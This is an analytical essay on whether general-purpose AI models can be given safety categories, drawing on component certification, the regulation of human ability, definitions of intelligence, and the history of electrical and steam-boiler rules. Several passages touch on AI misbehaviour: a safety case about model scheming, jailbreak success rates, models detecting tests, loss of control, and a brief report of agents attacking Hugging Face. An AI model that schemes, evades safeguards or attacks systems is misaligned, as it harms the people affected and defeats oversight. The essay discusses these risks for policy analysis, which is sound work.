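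McDermid and colleagues found the method difficult in practice. One of them advised on a flat motor for electric vehicles, which carmakers could use in several layouts, from a single motor on the rear axle to one on each of the four wheels. The same failure could presumably have different effects in each layout, since losing the motor on one wheel might pull the car sideways, while losing the only motor would stop it. They concluded that analysing all the possible layouts was more complex than analysing one actual design. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) also reports difficulties in applying the idea across a supply chain of carmakers, their suppliers and chipmakers.

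Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety-testing organisation, has a simpler scheme for electrical parts. According to UL Solutions' *The UL Component Recognition Classification*, a recognised component meets the relevant standards under stated "conditions of acceptability", such as a type of housing or wiring, or a temperature limit. A manufacturer that ignores these conditions can lose the certification. Motors are among the examples, so a motor can carry a safety mark before anyone builds it into a blender, although Ng's analogy might suggest otherwise.

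The mark does not certify the finished blender. In an older overview of its services, UL writes that some components are "incomplete in construction" or restricted in performance, but suitable for factory installation if the manufacturer knows their limits and UL investigates their use within those limits. The finished product therefore still gets its own examination. This seems better than relying on every integrator to read the component's documentation, though it requires an outside body with enough time to examine the products.

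Both schemes mainly address parts that fail. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and the conditions on housing, wiring and temperature keep a component within its physical limits. A recognised motor could still go into Ng's guided bomb and work perfectly. For a general-purpose model, the methods should therefore help more to prevent bad medical advice than to prevent a skilled break-in.

### A general-purpose model as a component

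McDermid and colleagues liken the assessment of safety elements out of context to the tests that AI developers run on their models. Both take place before anyone knows the final use. The developers' tests belong to upstream safety, which treats risk largely as an aspect of a model's capabilities.

Upstream and downstream safety have very different standards of evidence. Downstream engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours, whereas McDermid and colleagues examined model tests in which attempts to get around the safeguards succeeded tens of percent of the time. They add that even such a rate might be acceptable, depending on the use. Feakins and colleagues compare the capability thresholds of AI companies with safety integrity levels, which specify how reliably a safety function must work. An engineer chooses an integrity level after assessing the risk in a particular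 application, but a company has to set a capability threshold without that assessment.

McDermid and colleagues would connect the two fields with a modular safety case. The model's developer would argue that the model itself is safe, using tests of its capabilities and safeguards. Whoever adapts the model to a purpose would add a second argument, and whoever builds the surrounding system would add a third. The developer could also describe general ways the model tends to fail. For example, performance may drop when inputs differ from the training data. The maker of a self-driving car could then ask whether German road signs differ from French ones in ways that matter to the car.

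For the symptom checker from the opening example, a developer could write down quite ordinary assumptions. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) suggests asking who interacts with the model, who will use its output and what the output will become part of. The answers might look like this:

| Assumption of use | Who could check it | How it could stop being true |
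|---|---|---|
| A doctor reviews each answer before the patient acts on it | The clinic | Busy staff start forwarding answers unread |
| Patients write in a language the developer has tested | The company that sells the symptom checker | The company starts selling in another country |
| The model cannot order drugs or edit medical records | The company and the clinic | Someone connects it to the clinic's records |
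| The product uses the version of the model that the developer tested | The developer and the company | The developer updates the model remotely |

Every line of this table can be checked by someone. The clinic, for example, can check its own habits, which the developer cannot see. The last line is less of a problem for a motor, which stays the same after the carmaker fits it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists updates outside the system owner's control among the reasons ordinary safety cases do not transfer easily to AI. It adds that instructions, tools and sources of information all affect how a model behaves, so a change to any of them may require a new check.

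The method also has trouble with functions that a product doesn't need. An email assistant has no use for its model's ability to find security flaws. Car software often has the same problem, because a part designed for many vehicles contains functions that one vehicle will never use. ISO 26262 accepts this if the integrator can ensure that the unneeded functions stay inactive, and ZVEI notes that aviation projects remove the code. A car engineer can verify that the application calls only the intended functions. But a language model receives both wanted and unwanted requests as text through the same interface, so its developer has to rely on safeguards that work only most of the time.

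The method fails more completely when nobody acts as integrator. A patient who describes chest pains to a general chatbot has unknowingly turned it into a symptom checker, and won't consult a safety manual. The problem is worse with published weights. A developer could state that users must have permission to test the software they examine, but the person responsible for checking that assumption might be using the model to steal. People can also modify the model, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that safety properties do not automatically transfer to the modified versions.

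### One use at a time

Writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf argued that evaluating the risk of general models had become "intractable" because nobody had defined the conditions in which they would operate. Aviation authorities, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no standard assessment for a generic vehicle. Khlaaf therefore proposed defining the operating conditions for AI systems, known as an operational design domain, and assessing the risk of each intended use of a general model separately.

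Khlaaf's version of the domain has five headings: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system where harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race, and the assets at stake. In one example, developers train a skin cancer classifier on images that leave out some groups of patients. The application is health, the problem lies in the training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the likely harm is missed cancers on darker skin. Assessors multiply the probability of each hazard by its severity, add precautions, and repeat the calculation until they consider the system safe to deploy.

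Safety engineers have to start with the application because there are otherwise too many combinations to assess. Khlaaf's sample lists contain 17 areas of application, nine roles for a human who supervises or corrects the system, and seven kinds of asset. That gives a rough count of 17 × 9 × 7 = 1,071 combinations, not counting the other headings. Choosing a single area reduces this to 63. McDermid's motor was already hard to assess with four layouts. Many of the combinations would be irrelevant or nearly identical, but each area could also contain thousands of actual products.

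McDermid and colleagues agree that engineers cannot do this work by hand at the scale and pace of general-purpose AI, and suggest using AI to search for ways models go wrong. The analysis could then take much less work, but this would not provide an integrator in cases that lack one.

Khlaaf's proposal is strongest for companies that build products and can keep to a declared domain. It also doesn't assume that one test of a model could show whether every use is safe. But it doesn't settle how to estimate the probability of each hazard, which is particularly hard because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. An operational domain also offers little protection against someone who deliberately ignores it. A self-driving car can check its location before it starts, but a model often can't check what its user is doing, as the phishing example suggests.

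### A guarantee without assumptions

A developer could avoid most of these problems by showing that a model is unable to cause a certain harm. That guarantee would hold in every product, including ones nobody has thought of, so integrators would not have to check for that harm themselves.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried to use a published safety case. They invented RobotCorp, a company that plans to use an AI coding agent from Google DeepMind to write software for robots that share workspaces with people. DeepMind had argued that its model could not cause severe harm through scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that its developers do not share. The RobotCorp team asked whether it could treat this argument as the safety case for a component.

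DeepMind's safety case was not enough for RobotCorp. Its claim covered only uses inside Google, where the company could count on its own oversight of the model. Its threshold for harm was also far too high. Reviewers took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million, so an accident could cost a hundred times RobotCorp's limit without contradicting DeepMind's claim. The case also had unresolved weaknesses, identified by its own authors and outside reviewers. Even after narrowing the plan to a single coding agent for product developers, the team was still deciding whether to invest in more precautions and evidence, and had not decided to deploy.

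The trial covered one fictional company and one kind of risk, and DeepMind had not written its argument for customers. But the trial showed that this argument, which was about what the model could not do, relied on an easily missed assumption that Google's staff would catch problems. Customers who buy the model do not get those staff.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to supply a safety case for the model as a component, as suppliers do in other safety-critical industries. It would state the conditions under which the safety claim holds, the integrator's duties, the model's known failure modes, and the results of capability tests on an identified version. Integrators would need the capability results, much as they need a motor's temperature rating, to decide what else the product requires. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also expect that developers will soon be unable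 to argue that their most capable models lack dangerous abilities. The component's label would then have to describe a hazard that is present, and the safety argument would depend on the stated conditions.

Assessing products separately would miss some harms. If the booking systems for trains, planes and ferries all use the same model, one fault could stop them all on the same morning, even if each operator had checked its own system and planned for a breakdown. McDermid and colleagues would leave a ship's voyage-planning software to the maritime regulator, which understands ships, and have a national AI regulator look for failures that several industries would share.

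## What the comparison with human intelligence shows

A supplier can list the conditions in which a motor is safe, but nobody writes such a list for human intelligence. Surgery and fraud both require memory, planning and a good sense of what other people believe, and someone with these abilities could probably learn to do either. Governments license surgeons and punish fraudsters, but they have no safety category for the intelligence that both use.

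In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026), the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica applies this reasoning to AI. Everyone is capable of crime, and governments respond by punishing acts, assigning liability for harm and maintaining oversight. Stoica, who co-founded Databricks and other technology companies, thinks governments should likewise judge AI systems by what they do after release.

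### Licences, vetting and punishment

Societies already have tools for managing capable people, and none of them requires a theory of intelligence. Licences cover roles, so anyone may study anatomy, but a surgeon has to qualify before operating. Vetting covers access to dangerous things. For example, Guam's conditions for firearms include a minimum age of 21 and no physical infirmity that would prevent safe handling, according to Handgunlaw.us. Criminal law covers acts, so fraud is a crime whether the fraudster uses a telephone or a chatbot.

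Rules about acts also tend to last. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* that standards for personal and commercial conduct change slowly, whereas regulators who police the uses of a fast-changing technology have to keep catching up.

Stoica also notes that nobody can list a general-purpose system's uses in advance, and that it may later use tools that don't exist yet. Licensing authorities don't attempt such a list for people. A driving examiner watches one short drive, and traffic law, insurers and the police deal with how the person drives afterwards.

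But Stoica's own proposals go beyond punishing acts. He accepts tests before release as a baseline, and his examples include driving and medicine, where people have to show some ability before they start. He would also give developers more duties for more autonomous systems, whether or not those systems have harmed anyone. The comparison with people therefore allows for some classification in advance.

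### Laws that classify people by ability or knowledge

Governments classify people by ability more often than the analogy suggests, most simply through age limits. Under the U.S. Code, for instance, only people aged 18 or over may join the armed forces on a temporary wartime enlistment. Like a limit on training computation, an age limit is easy to check but is only a rough proxy for the ability that matters, in this case judgement.

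In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 ties legal capacity to the particular decision, so a person with dementia may have the capacity to choose a meal but not to sell a house.

The American armed forces test general ability directly. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on enlistment and induction of persons* (2024) limits recruits who score from the 10th percentile up to the 30th on the Armed Forces Qualification Test to 4% of a service's new recruits in a year, or 20% if the Secretary of Defense agrees. A service that takes many such recruits must run a preparatory course, and those who raise their scores enough are no longer subject to the limit.

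Death penalty cases show how hard it can be to apply a threshold to one person. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that states may not execute people with intellectual disabilities. Alabama's definition requires an IQ of 70 or below, serious difficulties in everyday functioning, and onset before 18. The Court's 2026 case *Hamm v. Smith* concerned Joseph Smith, a convicted murderer who had scored between 72 and 78 on five IQ tests. The lowest score had an error range of 69 to 75. Alabama suggested several ways to combine the scores, including the average (74.6), the median (74) and the highest score (78), but conceded that there was no consensus on whether or how to combine them.

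The trial court called Smith's intellectual functioning a close case, examined school records and family testimony, and found that Smith was disabled. In May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed Alabama's appeal without choosing a method, which left the lower court's ruling in place, according to PBS's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama’s bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability*. Psychologists have refined IQ tests for more than a century, much longer than the tests behind AI capability thresholds have existed, and the trial court still needed evidence of how Smith coped with ordinary life.

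All these laws set a minimum, since they apply to people who may have too little ability. A capability threshold for AI sets a maximum, and maximums on human ability are rare. Combat Sports Law's *Registering Your Hands As Deadly Weapons?* (2021) found that the old myth that martial artists must register their hands as deadly weapons is partly true in one US jurisdiction, Guam. Guam Code Annotated's *Karate and Judo Experts* requires anyone with a belt and one completed level of training to register with the tax department for five dollars. A registered expert who uses the art in an assault is guilty of aggravated assault.

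Guam's category of martial arts experts is easy to measure because a belt proves membership. It probably predicts harm poorly, since a beginner with one belt counts as an expert and a large, angry man with no training doesn't. It also exempts police officers and soldiers. The harsher punishment applies only to registered experts, which gives someone planning an assault a reason not to register.

The US Atomic Energy Act sets a more serious ceiling by restricting data about the design of nuclear weapons, whoever produced it and whatever they intend to do with it. The restriction covers a narrow body of knowledge and doesn't limit talent for physics. It also becomes much less effective once the information is public. In 1979 the government won a temporary court order to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper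 published similar information.

These examples show that law sometimes classifies ability or knowledge in advance. But they give little support to a category for high intelligence in general, because the ceilings apply to something much narrower.

### What an owner can do with a model

Stoica's strongest image is imprisonment. A government can hardly withhold a person's abilities from the world without locking the person up, which would be monstrous if they had committed no crime. A company can withhold a model by not releasing it, as Anthropic mostly did with Claude Mythos Preview. That is a loss for people who would have used the model well, but it doesn't take away anyone's freedom. The company can do this only while it alone controls the weights.

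Copying matters even more, because societies now rely on few people being both able and willing to do serious harm. In an invented example, one person in a thousand in a country of 10 million can break into a hospital's network, and one in a thousand would like to. If skill and malice are unrelated, about ten people have both. If everyone then had a model that supplied the skill, 10,000 people would be both able and willing, although nobody had become more malicious. Safeguards would stop many of them, and some would lose interest. But a police force that can cope with ten suspects may not cope with thousands, so punishing acts could become less effective even if the law stayed the same.

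Scale affects mistakes as well as crimes. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) points out that owners can copy an AI system along with everything it has learned, and run it faster by adding computing power. A model's fault can recur wherever people use it, while a surgeon's bad habit harms only that surgeon's patients, so assessing the model is much more valuable than assessing any one surgeon.

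Assessors can also test a model more thoroughly than they can test a person. Smith took the five IQ tests over decades, during which Smith grew up and went to prison. A developer can restore a model to the same state and repeat a test a hundred times, which reduces the random error in the average about tenfold. Repetition doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing or the model detects that it is being tested.

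Finally, a developer can alter a model by filtering its training data or retraining it after a worrying result, whereas no authority can remove a surgeon's knowledge of anatomy. A model's test results may be out of date after its next update, while a medical licence stays informative for years because doctors change fairly slowly.

These differences make classifying AI by ability more practical, and often more useful, than classifying people that way. They don't show which ability to classify, or whether there is a general one.

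### One intelligence or many

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many disputes about AI to different assumptions about intelligence. Realists think that intelligence is a single, universal capacity, and that scientists can discover how it works and rank systems by how closely they approach it. Pluralists think that there are many capacities, that each makes sense only in its own context, and that ranking very different systems against each other is impossible or meaningless.

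Desert ants illustrate the disagreement. An ant finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled, which works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest full of obstacles. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a path, in different ways. A pluralist would answer that human observers impose the description "path planning", and that the ant and the person face different problems.

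The best-known realist definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They expressed it as a sum:

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ in E of w(μ) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program. Each μ is an environment that gives the agent information and rewards it for what it does. E is the set of environments that count, which in the original version is every suitable environment a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect to earn in one environment. The weight w(μ) determines how much that environment counts. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's overall intelligence.

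Legg and Hutter set the weight at 2 to the power of −K(μ), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has about one millionth, so simple environments contribute most of the total. No general method can calculate K, so researchers can only approximate the score.

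As Oldenburg and colleagues note, the formula assumes that it makes sense to compare environments and add them up. A small example shows how much depends on the weights. Imagine that only three environments exist, and that two models earn these invented rewards:

| Model | Writing emails | Answering medical questions | Finding security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Flaw-finder | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

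With equal weights, both models score 0.63. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the adviser scores higher, 0.74 to 0.62. Reversing those weights puts the flaw-finder ahead, 0.65 to 0.50. A regulator who saw only the equal scores would not know that one model scored seven times as high as the other at finding flaws.

The formula also has no term for harm. It measures how well an agent achieves whatever goals the environment sets, so a successful fraudster and a successful surgeon can both score highly. Even if realists are right that intelligence is one thing, we can't tell how dangerous an agent is from how intelligent it is without a further argument about what very intelligent agents can or will do.

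Oldenburg and colleagues report that realists tend to support rules based on general capability, regardless of application, including licences for capable systems. That makes sense if one capacity underlies all of a model's abilities, because a model that improves at coding will probably also improve at breaking into computer systems, and a label on the whole model would cover both. Pluralists tend to prefer rules that vary by domain. Oldenburg and colleagues give the EU AI Act's categories for particular uses as an example, though the Act also has duties for general-purpose models.

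Views about intelligence and views about regulation are only loosely connected. A pluralist might consider finding flaws a distinct and dangerous skill, and want a safety category to cover it in any model that has it. A realist might consider intelligence a single capacity and still regulate only its uses, as governments do with people. Oldenburg and colleagues allow for such mixed positions. They also admit that pluralism makes the term "intelligence" almost uninformative, since every surviving species would have some, and suggest that a property such as danger to other agents would be more informative. A safety category could be based directly on that property.

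In *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025), the same three researchers offer a way around the dispute. They would measure generality, meaning a model's average performance across a range of tasks, without assuming that a hidden capacity produces it. In their example, an engineer can build a robot that is good at handball, badminton and polo without believing in "athletic intelligence". They add that an average is not enough, because two models with the same average may fail on different tasks, one only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. I expect a regulator would worry more about the first, since it can do the hard tasks.

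 The average also depends on which tasks the assessors include and how often each one appears, so the problem of choosing weights remains.

### Strange intelligence

Licensing works for people partly because human abilities come in familiar combinations. A driver who can park and merge can almost certainly also recognise a child in the road, so the examiner doesn't check. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives reasons to expect this inference to fail for AI. It describes AI as "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with poor performance in others, and sometimes combines insight with absurd mistakes in the same area. An image classifier may recognise objects in a huge range of conditions but confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle.

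Chilson and Schwitzgebel say such mistakes don't prove stupidity, since optical illusions fool people too. They reject the single scale of intelligence on which people usually place these systems. Someone could invent a formula that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula could give a very different result. They conclude that nobody should infer broad ability from one good result, such as a high IQ score, or a lack of ability from one bizarre failure.

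This argument weakens the part of the human analogy that relies on qualifications. A model that passes a medical exam may still give a patient advice that no doctor would give, and a model that makes basic arithmetic mistakes may still be good at finding security flaws. Assessors would therefore have to test each dangerous ability separately, which counts against a category for overall intelligence but not against categories for particular capabilities. The argument is mostly conceptual, and it would lose some force if AI abilities turned out to rise and fall together, which researchers can check statistically.

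### A pool of resources

The engineer Eric Drexler, who has long written about advanced AI, thinks the comparison with people misleads both sides. In AI Prospects' *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, he argues that intelligence is a resource for solving problems, and that the state of the art in AI is "a pool of resources, not a thing". Different models design proteins and write text, developers combine them as needed, and thousands of machines can run millions of copies.

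Drexler also separates learning from doing. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an adult intelligent for performing well, and in most humans the two abilities go together. AI developers can separate them by training a model on selected data, testing it, and only then deploying it. If the deployed model doesn't learn, its test results stay relevant until the developer changes the model, so a safety category assigned to the tested version would be fairly reliable.

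On this view, a regulator would do better to look at individual models and what people assemble from them than to classify the whole pool. But the pool can still contain something hazardous, and Drexler concedes in a footnote that powerful AI agents are possible and would pose challenges for security. He thinks their value is surprisingly small because other arrangements are equally capable and easier to manage. Developers evidently disagreed, since Aguirre reports that major companies were putting vast resources into autonomous systems by 2025. OpenAI's agents later attacked Hugging Face.

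### Superhuman generality as the regulated category

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues that governments should regulate general capability itself, even though the comparison with humans suggests leaving it alone. He defines full artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and he compares its range to that of a large group of experts combined. No person has ever had that range, so the absence of a law against it in people is little evidence about whether AI needs one.

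Aguirre thinks the most acute risks come from combining generality with high autonomy and high intelligence, and that generality alone isn't enough to make a system dangerous. A narrow system has a limited range of action, and a passive one leaves the action to people. A system with all three properties could pursue a goal in ways nobody foresaw, and could replace people wholesale. He compares a tool to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but has no plans, and such a system to a pet tiger.

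He proposes tiers based on how many of the properties are strong:

| Strong properties | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, with a shutdown switch nobody can remove |

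Aguirre would make it illegal to train or deploy systems above a fixed limit on computing power until countries agreed to lift the ban. He would also make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, meaning responsible for harm even without fault, as American law does with people who keep wild animals or carry out abnormally dangerous activities. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

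The incentives that regulation creates for developers may matter as much as its penalties. In testimony on openparliament.ca, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Canadian parliamentarians that extra oversight of general-purpose systems would encourage developers to build specialised ones, which most users in business, science and medicine want. Jeremie Harris, in testimony on the same site, argued that some extreme risks come from the model itself.

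Aguirre's tiers, which are based on the combination of skill, generality and autonomy, fit loss of control, where the system itself causes the harm, better than misuse, where a person supplies the goal and perhaps the autonomy as well. In a note, he says that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. This exception is sensible, but it means a single skill can be hazardous without generality or autonomy.

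The categories are also hard to measure. "Strong" autonomy includes systems that someone could easily modify to carry out long tasks without much oversight, so assessors would have to judge what users might add. Aguirre's limit on computing power is much easier to check, but it allows more capable models over time. He cites research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a model trained just under the limit after three years could match one that would originally have needed about 16 times as much computation.

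Aguirre's strongest claim, that superhuman AGI would be inherently uncontrollable, rests mainly on arguments about systems that did not exist when he wrote. Drexler expects manageable tools to be just as capable, and Aguirre also thinks they could provide almost everything people want from AI. But Aguirre expects competition between companies and countries to push developers towards the dangerous combination anyway, so he wants governments to make it a legal category before anyone builds it.

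## How electricity and steam power were made safe

Aguirre wants governments to write rules for a machine before anyone builds it, which they have seldom done. People who think safety categories belong on products often cite electricity and steam as the better precedent. In an essay for CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, the telecoms adviser Brian Williamson claims that nobody regulated steam, electricity or computing, although governments did regulate some applications. According to Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, American governments likewise regulated the effects of railways, such as rates and worker safety, but not the tracks and switches.

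The claim about tracks is out of date at best. Since 1971, American federal rules have sorted railway track into classes by condition, each with its own speed limit. Williamson's claim about steam and electricity is partly right, but it leaves out the rules most relevant to AI.

### Forty years of belts and shafts

The economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, who popularized the theory of general-purpose technologies in 1995, wanted to explain how one invention can raise productivity across a whole economy. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, quote their central idea, "innovational complementarities", which means that improvements in the general technology make research more productive in the industries that use it. Electric motors, for example, saved some energy, but factories gained more from the new layouts that motors made possible.

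Those gains took decades. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a typical factory of the 1880s, in which one steam engine turned iron shafts that ran the length of every ceiling. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The whole network turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room.

Factory owners first used electric motors to turn the old shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing pulleys. Owners later gave each group of machines a motor and a short shaft, and eventually put a motor on every machine. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Steam engines provided about 80% of the capacity for driving factory machinery around 1900. Electric motors' share passed half in about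 1919 and reached 78% in 1929.

David and Wright blame the delay mostly on old factories that still worked and so were unprofitable to replace. Electricity also became much cheaper after 1914. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year, but the rate rose above 5% between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright also credit changes in the labour market after mass immigration from Europe ended, so electrification was not the only cause of the surge. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) had compared this history with the puzzle of why measured productivity was not improving quickly at the time even though computers were.

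### From slow adoption to safety

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same history to AI. They separate four stages, each with its own limits on speed: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, adoption by individual users, and the slower spread through organisations and laws. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use, partly because it relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures to keep adoption slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

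They infer that safety work can largely follow applications. Since they think both benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, they want regulators to concentrate on its use, with exceptions such as transparency rules for developers. They argue that governments can regulate new dangerous uses as they appear, as regulators did when they introduced new curbs on trading after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, points out that this argument does not count against laws on the harms of today's AI.

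Critics mostly dispute the comparison with electricity. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), argues that the slowness of institutions reveals very little about the technology they are adopting. AI can do some of the thinking that earlier inventions only helped people do, so it may not belong in the same class as electricity. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to make the supposed limits irrelevant.

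Narayanan and Kapoor had already replied to this kind of criticism in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design. But they admit in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement.

The inference has a weakness even if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did. The forty-year delay was in electricity's benefits, which required new factories, but a live wire could kill people before those factories were built. By 1889, several New Yorkers had died from contact with overhead lines. Electric motors then accounted for only about a quarter of 1% of the horsepower in American factories, or a little over 15,000 out of 5.8 million, by Devine's figures.

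Narayanan and Kapoor now accept part of this. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they say an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, which is separate from their argument about slow economic change. The history of factory motors therefore supports their economic argument much better than their views on safety.

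### What the electrical rules applied to

Lawmakers took an interest in electric light before it was common. A committee of the British House of Commons met in 1879 to consider, among other things, the conditions under which public utilities should be allowed to supply it, according to *Forty Years of Edison Service*. Three years later, Thomas Edison opened the Pearl Street station in lower Manhattan. *Invention & Technology* describes it as the prototype for American central power stations and reports that a fire destroyed it in 1890.

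Fire insurers acted on electrical safety faster than American governments. New York's Board of Fire Underwriters had rules on the insulation and spacing of lighting wires by early 1882, months before the Pearl Street power station began service. Histories of the electrical code often mention that 65 New England textile mills with electric lights had 23 fires in about six months. Insurers had a reason to act because they paid for fire damage, and they could refuse to cover a badly wired mill.

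The most famous dispute was about voltage, the electrical "pressure" that pushes current through a wire. Edison's company sold direct current at about 110 volts, which could serve customers only within a mile or so. George Westinghouse's company sold alternating current, which a transformer can easily raise to a high voltage for transmission and lower again near the customer. High voltage made the lines dangerous, but it also made them useful because it reduced the power lost along the way. Power is voltage times current, and the heat lost in a wire is the square of the current times the wire's resistance. Sending 11,000 watts at 110 volts takes 100 amps, so a wire with a resistance of 0.1 ohms wastes 1,000 watts. At 1,100 volts the current is 10 amps and the same wire wastes 10 watts.

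In October 1889 a lineman, John Feeks, was electrocuted while working on telegraph lines above a Manhattan street. Telegraph lines normally carried low voltages, but a high-voltage lighting line had touched one of these lines elsewhere. It would have been wrong to classify the telegraph lines as low-risk because of their purpose.

Harold Brown, an engineer who worked closely with Edison's side, had proposed a limit of 300 volts on alternating current. After Feeks's death, Edison wrote that he would prefer to ban alternating current entirely. Williamson uses the episode to warn that competitors invent or exaggerate dangers. The warning is fair, since the limit would have crippled Westinghouse's business, but high voltage was in fact killing people. Legislators never imposed such a low general limit, and transmission lines now run at hundreds of thousands of volts. Engineers and regulators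 settled on precautions that increase with voltage, such as thicker insulation and more distance between wires and people. New York also forced companies to put wires underground.

Insurers sent an engineer, William Merrill, to examine the electrical displays at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. The testing laboratory he opened in 1894 became Underwriters Laboratories, whose scheme for certifying components was discussed earlier. By 1895 American electricians faced five competing sets of wiring rules. Insurers, electrical companies and engineers agreed on a single National Electrical Code in 1897. The code was a private document and became law only where a city or state adopted it.

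The rules that grew up over the following decades applied to several different things:

| What the rule applied to | Example | Did the customer's purpose matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | Early editions of the code had stricter requirements for high-voltage circuits | Very little |
| Wiring | A wire must be thick enough for its current, with a fuse that melts if the current is too high | Very little |
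| Appliances | Underwriters Laboratories tested lamps, heaters and other products separately | Yes |
| Trades | States and cities licensed electricians | No, though the kind of work did |
| Suppliers | State commissions regulated the rates of electricity companies | Sometimes, since rates could differ by type of customer |

Williamson is right that no government had a category for electricity in general. David and Wright describe how power companies largely escaped regulation by towns, which helped them build regional networks under state supervision. But many of the rules covered more than applications. For example, an inspector can approve a circuit without knowing whether it will power the blender or the dialysis machine in Ng's argument about motors.

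Voltage is an imperfect guide to harm. The current through a person's body is roughly the voltage divided by the body's resistance, which is about 100,000 ohms with dry skin and can fall to 1,000 ohms with wet skin. At 120 volts, the current is about 1.2 thousandths of an amp with dry skin, which a person can barely feel, but can reach 120 thousandths with wet skin, which can stop the heart. A carpet spark may reach thousands of volts without doing damage, because it carries so little charge.

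A rule about voltage can miss dangers that depend on how an appliance is used. Hair dryers run on the same supply as bedside lamps, but people use them near baths. In the early 1980s, more than ten Americans a year died when a dryer fell into water. From 1991, Underwriters Laboratories required dryers to cut off the current on immersion, even when switched off, and deaths fell to roughly one or two a year. Safer bathroom sockets and public warnings probably account for some of the improvement. There is no good before-and-after comparison for the electrical code itself, because counts of fires and shocks from the 1890s are patchy and the number of installations was growing quickly.

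### Boilers

A boiler heats water in a closed vessel to well above its normal boiling point. If the metal gives way, much of the water turns to steam almost at once and blows the vessel apart. American steamboats used high-pressure boilers because these were light and powerful, and captains liked to race. Narayanan and Kapoor list steamboats among the industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation stopped them.

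At first, people disagreed about why boilers exploded. One theory blamed hydrogen, supposedly released when water touched red-hot iron. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia investigated with money from the US Treasury, which historians often call the first federal grant for experimental research. Its committee heated boilers, burst some of them on purpose and measured how the strength of the metal changed with temperature. The experiments did not support the hydrogen theory. Ordinary steam pressure could burst a boiler violently, especially if the metal was weak or the water had run low.

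Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after an explosion on the *Moselle* at Cincinnati killed well over a hundred people. Owners had to have their boilers inspected every six months, and a court would presume negligence after an explosion unless the owner proved otherwise. But the law set no pressure limit and no test for a boiler to pass, so an inspector could approve almost anything. The Patent Office estimated in a report that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848, a period that includes ten years under the law.

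The second law, in 1852, was much more specific. It set a maximum of 110 pounds per square inch for a new boiler 42 inches across with quarter-inch plates, and inspectors rated other high-pressure boilers by the same standard. To test each boiler, they filled it with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the working limit. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that failed would leak or split without exploding. The law also required licences for engineers and pilots on passenger steamers.

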